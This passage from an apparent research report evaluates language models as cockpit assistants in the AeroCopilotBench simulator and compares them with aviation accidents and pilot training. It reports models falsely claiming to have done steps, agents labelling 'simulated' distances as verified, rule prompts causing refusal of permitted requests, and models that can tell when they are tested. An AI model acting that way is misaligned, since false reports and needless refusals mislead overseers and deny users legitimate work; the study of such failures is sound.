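The simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, so this variation comes from the models. They ran at a low temperature, 0.2, which still leaves some randomness.

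A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that fails a task one time in three will pass a single test 67% of the time, three in a row 30% of the time, and ten in a row about 2%. Testers would need to run every emergency many times to find such a weakness.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this kind of consistency. If *p* is a model's success rate on one task, then

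consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

The measure is 1 if, for each task, the model succeeds in every run or fails in every run. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9. The AeroCopilotBench results give about 0.73 across the 12 models, compared with an expected 0.33 for a model with a 50% chance of success on each run. A model that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

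Newer models are not necessarily much steadier. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years on two general benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but the models' overall reliability score, which covers steadiness, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly.

### The best model is not best in every emergency

The overall rates hide large differences between emergencies:

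| Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure and shutdown, Piper | 12 | 97% | 86% | 100% |
| Engine restart, Cessna | 10 | 73% | 100% | 97% |
| Landing without engine power, Cessna | 8 | 92% | 25% | 25% |
| Electrical fire, Cessna | 10 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Engine fire, Cessna | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Engine fire, Piper | 4 | 8% | 67% | 8% |
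| Engine failure just after take-off, Cessna | 2 | 33% | 83% | 17% |

GPT-5.6 Sol handled an engine fire correctly in every run in the Cessna but in only one of 12 in the Piper. The 12 models handled the electrical fire correctly in only 19 of 360 runs, and nine of them never did.

Some of these rates come from only six or 12 runs, so they are imprecise. Kinds of emergency with more tasks also count more towards the overall rate. If all 12 kinds counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would fall from 72.6% to 65.6%, but it would still rank first.

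The team reports no scores for human pilots, so it is unclear whether 72.6% is better or worse than a pilot would do from memory under the same strict scoring.

### Most failed runs were unfinished

The models failed in 1,604 of the 2,628 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Met every critical goal but not all the others | 1,068 | 66.6% |
| Missed at least one critical goal | 516 | 32.2% |
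| Met every goal but broke a safety rule | 20 | 1.2% |

In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the essential result but left out other required steps. How much this matters depends on the missing step. A pilot can manage without cabin heat after a fire, but leaving equipment powered when the handbook calls for an immediate cut in electrical load could make an electrical fault worse. The scoring treats both as failures, so the success rate is a poor guide to how dangerous the failures were.

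The last row understates how often models broke a safety rule. They did so in 296 runs, about 11% of the total, but in 276 of those they also left a goal unmet, so those runs are counted in the first two rows.

A model can also avoid breaking rules by doing too little. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a rule in only one of 219 runs, but in 40% of runs it broke no rules and left the emergency procedure unfinished, which may still leave the aircraft unsafe.

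### Forgetting a step the model knows

To find out why the models failed, the team read all 557 failed runs from four models that show their reasoning: Qwen3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5 122B. A run could have more than one kind of failure.

Inconsistent execution was the most common kind of failure, occurring in 54% of the failed runs. Usually the model left out a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, and gave no reason. Less often, it set a control correctly and later changed it to a wrong value.

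A separate count covered all 12 models and compared only runs of the same task. When GPT-5.6 Sol omitted a step, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs 88% of the time. The figure was above 50% for ten of the models. When a model omitted a step in one run but carried it out in another, it evidently could carry out the step, but not reliably.

Some models planned a step but never carried it out, or claimed at the end to have done something they had not. DroneServer's models made similar false reports, and the remedy is similar. Ordinary code can compare the switch positions with the procedure and list any missed steps.

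Running the same model several times would be harder to use in flight, because a real emergency can't be restarted for each run as a simulation can. The model could write several plans before operating any controls, and software could flag any step that appears in only some of them. But this would take longer and would not catch a step missing from every plan.

### General knowledge against the handbook

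In 39% of the failed runs, the model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the handbook. The same reasons often appeared in different models. The team found five that at least three of the four models shared:

| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What the models did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire, Cessna | Open the vents only once the fire is out | Opened them while the fire warning was on | To clear the smoke |
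| After an electrical fire, Cessna | Restore certain systems if the flight needs power | Left cabin heat, the standby battery or avionics off | Safer after a fire |
| Voltage or alternator fault, Cessna | Switch off the first avionics circuit | Left it on | Needed for navigation and radio |
| Engine fire, Piper | Open the cowl flap, which lets air through the engine compartment | Closed it | To starve the fire of air |
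| Propeller turning too fast, Piper | Reduce power and speed, but keep the engine running | Shut down the engine and feathered the propeller | The speed control must have failed |

Each reason sounds sensible, and some would be right in another aircraft or at another point in the emergency. Smoke in the cabin is dangerous, for example, but the Cessna's procedure calls for opening the vents only after the fire is out. A model needs the handbook for this aircraft to determine that a cowl flap should be open during a fire in this engine.

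The second row is the weakest example of a dangerous mistake. Under the handbook's procedure, the pilot restores power only if the aircraft needs it to reach a suitable landing place, so a cautious pilot might also leave some equipment off. The benchmark counts any departure from its encoded procedure as a failure, even one a pilot could defend.

Better models made fewer unexplained mistakes but about as many explained ones. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, the numbers of unmet goals and broken rules without a stated reason were 526, 241, 109 and 114. Each model had between 117 and 164 with a stated reason. The stated reasons may not be the real causes of the actions.

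The team then looked at the 20 tasks in the four kinds of emergency where these shared reasons appeared. They fitted a straight line to the results of all 12 models:

success on a group of tasks = constant + slope × overall success

| Group of tasks | Slope | GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks with shared wrong reasons | 0.38 | 40% |
| 20 other tasks, equally hard for the four weakest models | 1.42 | 80% |
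| All 53 other tasks | 1.23 | 85% |

When one model's overall success rate was ten percentage points higher than another's, the better model typically did about four points better on the tasks with shared wrong reasons and 14 points better on the equally hard comparison tasks. The weakest models succeeded in about 5% of runs in both groups of tasks.

This is probably because a stronger model is better at remembering and completing its plan, which does not help if the plan is wrong. The models probably all learned from much of the same general text about aviation, where advice to clear smoke or starve a fire is common but the details of a 1995 Piper handbook are rare.

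The task selection somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The team picked emergencies in which three of four models had made the same mistake, and one of those four was among the strongest tested, so the selection was bound to include tasks on which strong models do badly. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the four, still succeeded half as often on these tasks as on the comparison tasks.

### The fire warning that had to be wrong

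Models also dismissed correct warnings that showed their plan had failed. In one electrical fire, Qwen3.7 Max saw that the fire warning was still on and decided it was "likely a latched warning from the event", meaning one that stays on after the problem has gone, until someone resets it. In the run described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro also guessed that the light might stay on "until we reset things".

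Some real warnings do latch, so the idea had some basis, but DeepSeek was wrong to act on it without testing it. It had already seen that the standby battery switch was armed. Switching it off would have taken one action and would have put out the fire in the simulator.

Wrongly dismissing the warning was also more dangerous than wrongly believing it. Believing a false warning would have kept the vents closed and the power off for a few more seconds, but this warning was true, so dismissing it sent air and electricity to a fire. Pilots learn to look for a second source of evidence before they reject a warning, whereas these models only re-examined the same warning and produced a reason to ignore it.

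### What a written checklist might change

The benchmark's largest difference from real flying is that it doesn't give the model a checklist. Pilots memorise a few urgent actions and read the rest from a checklist. If the prompt included the Cessna's electrical-fire checklist, which begins with "standby battery off", the model would probably omit that step less often.

Nobody appears to have run these tasks with the checklist supplied, or with models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Supplying the checklist might not prevent errors. In the most similar aviation test, by Arnold and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus gave the wrong flap advice even though it could search the aircraft's manuals. However, that model dates from 2024, and the correct setting was in a 419-page handbook. A one-page checklist would be much harder to overlook.

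Studies of office procedures give a better idea of what happens when a model is given the written steps. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open models procedures for tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. They either put the whole procedure in the prompt or had software release one step at a time, as when one pilot reads out a checklist and waits for each answer. Across 15,475 trials, models given the whole procedure used at least half of the expected tools in 76% to 95% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 95% to 99% when they were given one step at a time.

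Completing half of the steps would be a poor standard for an emergency checklist. When Schabert and Peters counted only trials in which the model used every expected tool, two of the more capable models did slightly worse when given one step at a time. GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. The capable models also gave slightly fewer correct answers this way, and results were worse on procedures with many branches because the model could not look ahead. Emergency checklists often branch, for example on whether the fire is out.

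The wording of the procedures made a larger difference. When Schabert and Peters rewrote them with exact tool names, numerical limits and explicit exceptions, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%. Adding only words such as "must" had little effect. Handbooks leave some details to a trained pilot's judgement, so an operator might have to rewrite them for a model and then show that the new version means the same as the original.

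A written procedure can also make a model too cautious. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested models on customer-service tasks, some permitted by the rules and some forbidden. In the banking tasks, adding the written rules to the prompt raised the share of forbidden requests that the model blocked from 65% to 100%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that it completed from 70% to 58%. Separate software that checked each action against the rules also blocked every forbidden request, and the model still completed 70% of the permitted ones.

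*MENTOR* (2026) describes software that translates a manual into formal logic, checks each action the model proposes, and reminds the model of steps it has not yet done. With this software, small open models followed procedures better than commercial models did without it.

This approach suits the failures in AeroCopilotBench. A reminder would address the forgotten steps, and a check before each action could keep the vents closed while the fire warning is on. The Beihang team has already written the Cessna and Piper procedures as rules that software can check, and the simulator detects many violations as they happen but does not report them to the model.

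However, the language model has less to do if software holds the complete checklist and checks every step. The team confirmed that each task was solvable by running a prepared sequence of actions that met every goal and broke no rule. A model would still be useful for recognising which emergency is happening, or for combining two procedures when two systems fail together. The benchmark only partly tests recognition and does not appear to test combining procedures.

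### Knowledge tests and flight predictions

A model that answers questions about aviation well may still carry out a procedure badly. The Beihang team gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn from flight manuals, regulations and the two handbooks. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, while success in the cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. Qwen3.5 397B answered about as many questions correctly as DeepSeek V4 Pro but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit. Another benchmark, *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), has 300 multiple-choice questions, half of them about airport ground operations. The best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%. Brooker and Hughes compare this with about 95% for aviation professionals, but that figure comes from an informal quiz at a conference. They also corrected two wrong answers in their key after nearly all the models disagreed with it,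 and they exclude safety-critical uses. *PilotBench* tests whether models can predict how an aircraft will move, using 708 recorded segments of real flights. A conventional forecasting program had a combined error of 7.0, while language models typically had 11 to 14. In the climb and on approach, the language models' error rose above 13, while the conventional program's stayed below 8.

### No flying and no clock

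The PilotBench results support the Beihang team's decision to leave the flight path to the captain. But that decision removes much of what makes an emergency difficult. The imaginary captain never loses control, asks a question or needs the model to call out a falling airspeed. In a real cockpit, the model would have to work through the checklist while watching the flight path, and the captain would have to supervise the model while flying.

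The simulator also does not measure time. Each run could last up to 48 turns, where a turn is one response from the model and may include several actions. The cockpit changes only when the model operates a control, so taking a minute to think doesn't make a fire burn longer. The models ran at a high reasoning setting, which usually makes answers slower.

AeroCopilotBench does not report response times, so the times per turn used here are illustrative. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.4 turns per run, which would take about 40 seconds at three seconds per turn and about 134 seconds at ten. The gliding light aeroplane from the start of this report would lose about 1,760 feet in 134 seconds. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 34.7 turns, which at ten seconds each would take nearly six minutes, longer than the whole glide from 3,000 feet.

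An engine failure at 800 feet leaves about a minute to act, or six turns if each takes ten seconds. The model would have to take the most urgent actions first and accept that it might not finish the rest. The benchmark rewards this only through a few rules about early actions, such as setting the glide speed. Otherwise, completing the vital steps in the first two turns scores no higher than reaching them in the fortieth.

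## How pilots are trained to handle conflicting cues

An aircraft's instruments, warnings and radio instructions sometimes contradict each other. In *AeroCopilotBench*, some models explained away a fire warning that stayed on after they thought they had put out the fire. Pilots make similar mistakes and learn several methods for avoiding them. These methods have failed in well-documented accidents, some of which led to changes in the training.

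### Checking one instrument against another

A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and has to rely on instruments. If the attitude indicator shows the wings level, but the compass heading is drifting to the right and the turn indicator shows a right turn, at least one instrument is wrong. The compass and turn indicator agree and work on different principles, so the pilot should doubt the attitude indicator and fly by the other two. The FAA's *Instrument Flying Handbook* teaches pilots to cross-check their instruments continuously and warns against staring at one, leaving one out, or relying too heavily on one.

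The method works only if the instruments are unlikely to fail together. If each of two sensors is wrong with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures has a cause that affects both, then

P(both wrong) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

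### Flying without a reliable airspeed: Air France 447

Ice was a shared cause of sensor failure on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings had become unreliable.

Pilots can fly without the airspeed indicator by setting a nose angle and thrust known to be safe, then working out which reading is wrong. This works because an aeroplane held at a given nose angle and thrust settles at a predictable speed. Above 10,000 feet, Airbus's memory procedure calls for the nose five degrees up and climb thrust. Air France 447 had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and it would probably have flown on safely if the crew had kept the nose angle and thrust roughly unchanged.

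According to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the pilot flying instead raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered the aircraft was about 50 knots slower. A continuous stall warning then began. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot flying kept raising it.

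After 54 seconds, the warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Its measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected them as invalid, which disabled the stall warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. This made it seem that lowering the nose, the correct action, caused the stall and that raising it ended the stall. The recordings cannot show whether the pilot drew that conclusion. All 228 people on board died less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

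The pilot monitoring did challenge the pilot flying, pointing out that the aircraft was climbing and asking several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft continued to climb. The pilot monitoring later took control without completing the spoken handover described at the start of this report, and the pilot flying took it back without saying anything.

Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. AVweb also reports that neither had trained for flying with questionable airspeeds, but according to the BEA's training records, all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on this, the pilot flying four months before the accident. The BEA's narrower criticism was that the copilots had not practised the procedure at high altitude. They had learned the right response but did not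 recognise that they needed to use it.

### Two instructions at once: Überlingen

When instructions conflict, a fixed priority lets the crew act without debating which to follow. If two airliners come too close, their collision-avoidance systems, called TCAS, coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". A controller's instruction can disrupt this coordination because the controller may not know which instruction either crew has received from TCAS.

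On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the times to the second.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | – |
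| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot says that TCAS is calling for a climb; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | – |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points this out again | – |
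| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had a bad priority rule. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but a priority rule works only if both crews follow the same one. The BFU found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

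The controller also wrongly told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. The controller was working alone at two workstations and never understood the Boeing crew's report that they were descending on a TCAS instruction.

The copilot was right both times he questioned the descent, but he was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official role on the flight. A challenge helps only if the person in command considers it. The BFU noted that the Tupolev's crew had received training on TCAS, but none of them had practised complete flights as a team in a simulator.

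The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction, and international procedures now require this. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives TCAS instructions precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

### Several alarms from one fault: the 737 MAX

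For the most urgent emergencies, pilots memorise the first actions because looking for a checklist would take too long. One such emergency on the Boeing 737 is a runaway stabiliser, in which part of the tail keeps moving and pushes the nose up or down. The pilot holds the control column firmly, disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle, sets two switches to "cutout", and adjusts the stabiliser by hand.

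Memorised actions help only if the pilot recognises the emergency. Two 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, crashed after a new control function, MCAS, moved the stabiliser nose-down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. The false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how far the crews' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed.

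Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots saw one clear problem instead of several alarms. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise the problem and act immediately. In the real flights, MCAS also stopped and started again, and on Lion Air 610 it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

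A different Lion Air crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault on its previous flight. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. When the captain switched the system back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. Switching it back on was a quick test of the diagnosis, the kind of test that DeepSeek V4 Pro skipped in *AeroCopilotBench*.

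On the accident flight, the first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Asking someone outside the aircraft is a sensible cross-check, but the altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder, so it may repeat the error the pilot is trying to find.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond. It also called for diagnostic tools that show crews which action to take first. A language model might help by tracing several alarms to one cause, but its makers would have to test it with all the alarms sounding. Most of the experiments in this report staged a single emergency with a clear sign of what was wrong.

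### Deciding with and without time: US Airways 1549

Crews with a few minutes to spare can use a structured decision method such as FORDEC, which psychologists at the German Aerospace Center developed and many European airlines teach. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. With a suspected fuel leak, the crew would first establish how much fuel is missing, then list the airports in range and compare their runways and weather. They would choose one, divide up the work, and check later that the facts still support the choice. Listing the options as a separate step makes it harder to settle on the first one that comes to mind, and the final check gives the crew a planned time to admit a mistake.

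The crew of US Airways 1549 had no time for this. Their Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting geese near New York's LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009. The NTSB's accident report shows how quickly they decided:

| Time after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The captain takes control |
| 17 seconds | The captain calls for the checklist, which the first officer already has out |
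| 60 seconds | The captain tells controllers that they may end up in the Hudson River |
| 134 seconds | The captain rules out Teterboro, another nearby airport |
| 137 seconds | The captain tells controllers that they will be in the Hudson |
| 212 seconds | The aircraft touches down on the river |

Everyone survived. The NTSB later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

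| Attempt | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, after a 35-second delay | 0 of 1 |

The pilots in the simulator knew what was coming and turned at once, but they still failed in nearly half of these attempts. The NTSB added the 35-second delay to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the loss of thrust and choose a plan. A single delayed run cannot show exactly when a return became impossible, but the flight data make the result plausible. The aircraft fell from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds. At that rate, it would have lost more than 1,200 feet during a 35-second delay, and about 900 feet in the nearly 26 seconds GPT-5 took on average to choose a drone's landing site.

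The captain also weighed what would happen if he was wrong. He told investigators that a turn towards LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice" that ruled out every other option, and the route back crossed Manhattan.

The crew were trained to follow their airline's handbook, which required the pilot flying to keep control of the aircraft while the pilot monitoring identified the problem, carried out any immediate actions and then ran the checklist. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain took over with the words "my aircraft" and flew while the first officer worked through the checklist.

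But Airbus had written that checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet. It was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged. The captain had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, without waiting for that step. The NTSB found that this kept the aircraft's stall protection available, and that the crew would not have started the unit in time if they had followed the checklist in order. Software that enforced the written order would have prevented one of the most useful actions of the flight.

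Ranking warnings in a fixed order also did some harm. Airbus had ranked the aircraft's spoken warnings to avoid overwhelming the crew, and warnings about the ground silenced the one about low speed. The captain believed he was flying at a safe speed, but he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed during the last 200 feet of the descent. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload.

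### Familiar emergencies that come as a surprise

Pilots usually know what a simulator session will contain, so they can practise a response without practising how to recognise when they need it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that recurrent training already covers: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in its familiar training form and in a less predictable form, as it might occur on a real flight.

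When the pilots faced the emergency in its familiar form, they responded appropriately and in much the same way. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. The same pilots flew both versions, so a lack of basic skill cannot explain the difference. A good score in a predictable test evidently overstates how well a pilot will do in flight.

Less predictable training may help pilots handle surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise handling an aircraft with control problems. One group knew what to expect, while the other met the problems in an unpredictable and varied order. The second group did better in a surprise test, but with groups this small, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

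Airlines have begun to train this way on a larger scale. The International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual on evidence-based training in 2013. The older approach had crews repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres, many chosen because of accidents in early jets. In evidence-based training, training departments use data from accidents and routine flights to choose more varied scenarios. Instructors assess general abilities, such as managing workload and solving problems, as well as whether the pilot flew each manoeuvre correctly. A pilot in a simulator still expects something to go wrong, so even this training cannot fully reproduce the surprise of a real failure.

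Human pilots also make mistakes, so it would be unfair to judge a language model by comparing its worst answers with the crew's handling of US Airways 1549. A fairer test would give pilots and models the same unexpected emergencies and the same time limit, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Language models with contradictory inputs

No published test appears to have given a language model conflicting instrument readings from an aircraft in flight. The closest evidence comes from wearable sensors, robots and written instructions.

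*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tested four open models on sensor data that conflicted with a user's statement. For example, a watch's sensors indicated walking, but the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. The sensors were always right. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Form of the sensor data | Followed the sensors | Followed the user | Chose neither |
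|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers from motion sensors | 0–2% | 90–100% | 0–9% |
| A log of events in a home, with room names | 8–38% | 63–92% | 0–6% |
| Health readings with labels and normal values | 5–55% | 0–15% | 30–83% |

The first row may be weak evidence about trust. The models received 14 figures with labels such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X", and few people could tell walking from sitting from those either. If a model cannot interpret the numbers, it is reasonable for it to rely on a plain sentence instead. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the rates may not apply to those.

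When the readings came with labels and normal values, the models rarely followed the user's false claim. A cockpit assistant should therefore receive "left airspeed 60 knots, right airspeed 270 knots, normal 270" instead of a stream of unlabelled values. Even with labels and normal values, the models often picked an answer that neither the readings nor the user's claim supported.

The format of the data also matters when no readings conflict. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five older models on indoor air and safety readings. When checking individual readings against their limits, GPT-4o scored 76% if the readings came in sentences and 60% if the same readings came in a table. This gap resembles the one between pilots' performance in familiar and unfamiliar versions of an emergency, although the cause is surely different.

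Iqbal also tested whether models notice when several readings are high but none is over its limit. The benchmark adds up each concentration *C* as a share of its limit *L*:

*E* = *C*₁/*L*₁ + *C*₂/*L*₂ + … + *C*ₙ/*L*ₙ

In one example, four pollutants were each at 80% to 82% of their limits, which adds up to 3.23, and any total above 1 should prompt a warning. The models nearly always caught a single reading over its limit, but they mostly called the air safe in these combined cases. Some of those answers are defensible, because the formula is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and the scoring was strict. Still, the result is a reason to calculate combined limits in ordinary code, which can do this sum without error.

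Images and text can conflict too. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired pictures with false captions and asked models to report what one of the two contained. Almost all the models became less accurate when the other source disagreed, even though they had been told which one to use. An outdated map label on a correct photograph could mislead a drone's model in the same way.

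Robots often carry on with an instruction that no longer makes sense. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models that turn camera images and instructions directly into a robot arm's movements. Some instructions referred to an object that was not there, while others contradicted themselves or asked for something physically impossible. The models completed the original task 17 to 56 percentage points less often than with valid instructions. However, the arms often still moved towards the original object and failed later, so the drop is not good evidence of caution. Telling the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help, and it made some of them worse at valid tasks. A drone that behaved this way might keep flying towards a landing pad that was no longer usable.

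Developers can train models to handle conflicting cues. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) describes a driving model trained to follow safe navigation instructions and to recognise when an instruction conflicts with the scene.

Like the Air France crew, language models can fail to use an ability they have when it is needed. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that many models, especially commercial ones, are good at spotting contradictory instructions when asked to look for them. When simply told to carry out the instructions, they often answered without mentioning the contradiction.

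Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines as a rule for which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. This is the same idea as ranking TCAS above a controller. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with two levels of priority. With many levels, the best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only 42.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 39.4%. An aircraft needs more than two levels, since avoiding the ground ranks above TCAS. Its list would be shorter and change less than the benchmark's, so a model would probably do better, but there is no need to rely on a model for a ranking that never changes.

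Language-model agents can also notice contrary evidence without correcting their mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by teams of language-model agents on long computer tasks. In 68 runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before its effects did. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. When agents did change their plans, they typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem came back in another form. Because the paper examined only failed runs, these figures do not show how often contrary evidence leads agents to correct themselves in time.

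### Building the methods around a model

Engineers can put much of what pilots learn into ordinary software, so that it does not depend on the model's judgement.

| Trained method | What ordinary software can do | What is left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | Compare independent sensors and flag disagreements | Interpreting a conflict that no rule covers |
| Known pitch and power | Hold preset values when airspeed is unreliable | Nothing |
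| Fixed priorities | Block any action that breaks a higher-ranking instruction | Understanding requests in ordinary language |
| Memory items | Start the first actions when a sensor detects a listed emergency | Recognising emergencies that no sensor detects |
| A second pilot's challenge | Compare a proposal with maps, fuel and position | Objecting to a mistake that nobody foresaw |
| FORDEC | Require a list of options and a later check | Finding the right facts and options |

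*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) shows how well independent sensors can work. A language model planned tasks for a simulated lunar rover, and separate software used physical measurements to judge whether each action had succeeded, answering yes, no or undecided. Across 2,177 actions, only 0.26% of the software's definite answers were wrong. The tradeoff was that it often gave no definite answer. For example, it left 22.4% of its judgements about placing objects undecided, mostly because the camera could not see the spot.

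*CoreSense* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide whether a robot should proceed, observe again, abstain or ask a person, depending on how well the evidence agrees. A rover can wait and look again, but an aircraft without engine power cannot abstain for long, so its rules would also need a default action for when time runs out. Pilots use pitch and power settings as such a default, to keep the aircraft flying while they find out what is wrong.

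The second pilot is harder to replace. A second language model could review the first one's plan, but the formula for two sensors also applies to two models. If both hold the same mistaken belief, as several models did in *AeroCopilotBench*, they will confirm each other's mistake. Human crews can also share mistakes, but the copilot at Überlingen had noticed what his captain disregarded.

### Licensing a pilot and testing a model

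An examiner sees a pilot handle only a few emergencies and must infer how the pilot would handle the rest. That inference is reasonable if the pilot's skill is fairly stable from day to day and carries over to similar situations. If the pilot fails, an instructor can identify the weakness, correct it and arrange another test. The captain of Air France 447 failed a test flight on the A330 in January 2007, received further training and passed a month later. The copilot in the left seat had eight recorded checks or training sessions from October 2007 to March 2009.

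None of this prevented the accident, so a licence does not guarantee that a pilot will respond correctly. But examiners have long experience of how people's performance in a simulator relates to their performance in flight, including the ways simulator performance can be misleading, and nobody has comparable experience with language models.

The available evidence suggests that a few good results are a less reliable guide to a model's ability than to a pilot's. An examiner who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on engine fires in the Cessna would have passed it, but it nearly always failed on engine fires in the Piper. Models can also succeed and fail on the same task under identical conditions, and they may answer differently when the same facts are given in another format.

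Models do have some advantages as examinees. They don't get tired or learn to expect the test in the way a pilot does between sessions, although some recent models can tell when they are being tested. Testers can also run a model through thousands of emergencies, which no pilot could fly. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

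3 / *n*

so 1,000 perfect runs would put the rate below 0.3%. This applies only to emergencies like those in the test, and a mistake that the test missed would be present in every aircraft that used the model. Pilots' mistakes vary more from one cockpit to the next.

Training a pilot to recover better from stalls is unlikely to worsen the pilot's radio work, but further training a language model to fix one procedure can change its behaviour elsewhere. A new prompt or an update by the company that hosts the model can do the same. An operator would therefore have to keep using the same model and prompt that passed the test, and repeat the whole test after any change.

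## What certification asks: DO-178C and the rules being written for machine learning

Regulators approve aircraft software mainly by examining how its developers specified, wrote and checked it, whereas they license pilots by watching them fly. The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence the developers must supply. The software standard DO-178C works well when developers write down what the software should do before they code it. A language model learns its behaviour from text instead, and regulators have not yet decided what evidence should replace the usual documents.

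### From a hazard to a list of objectives

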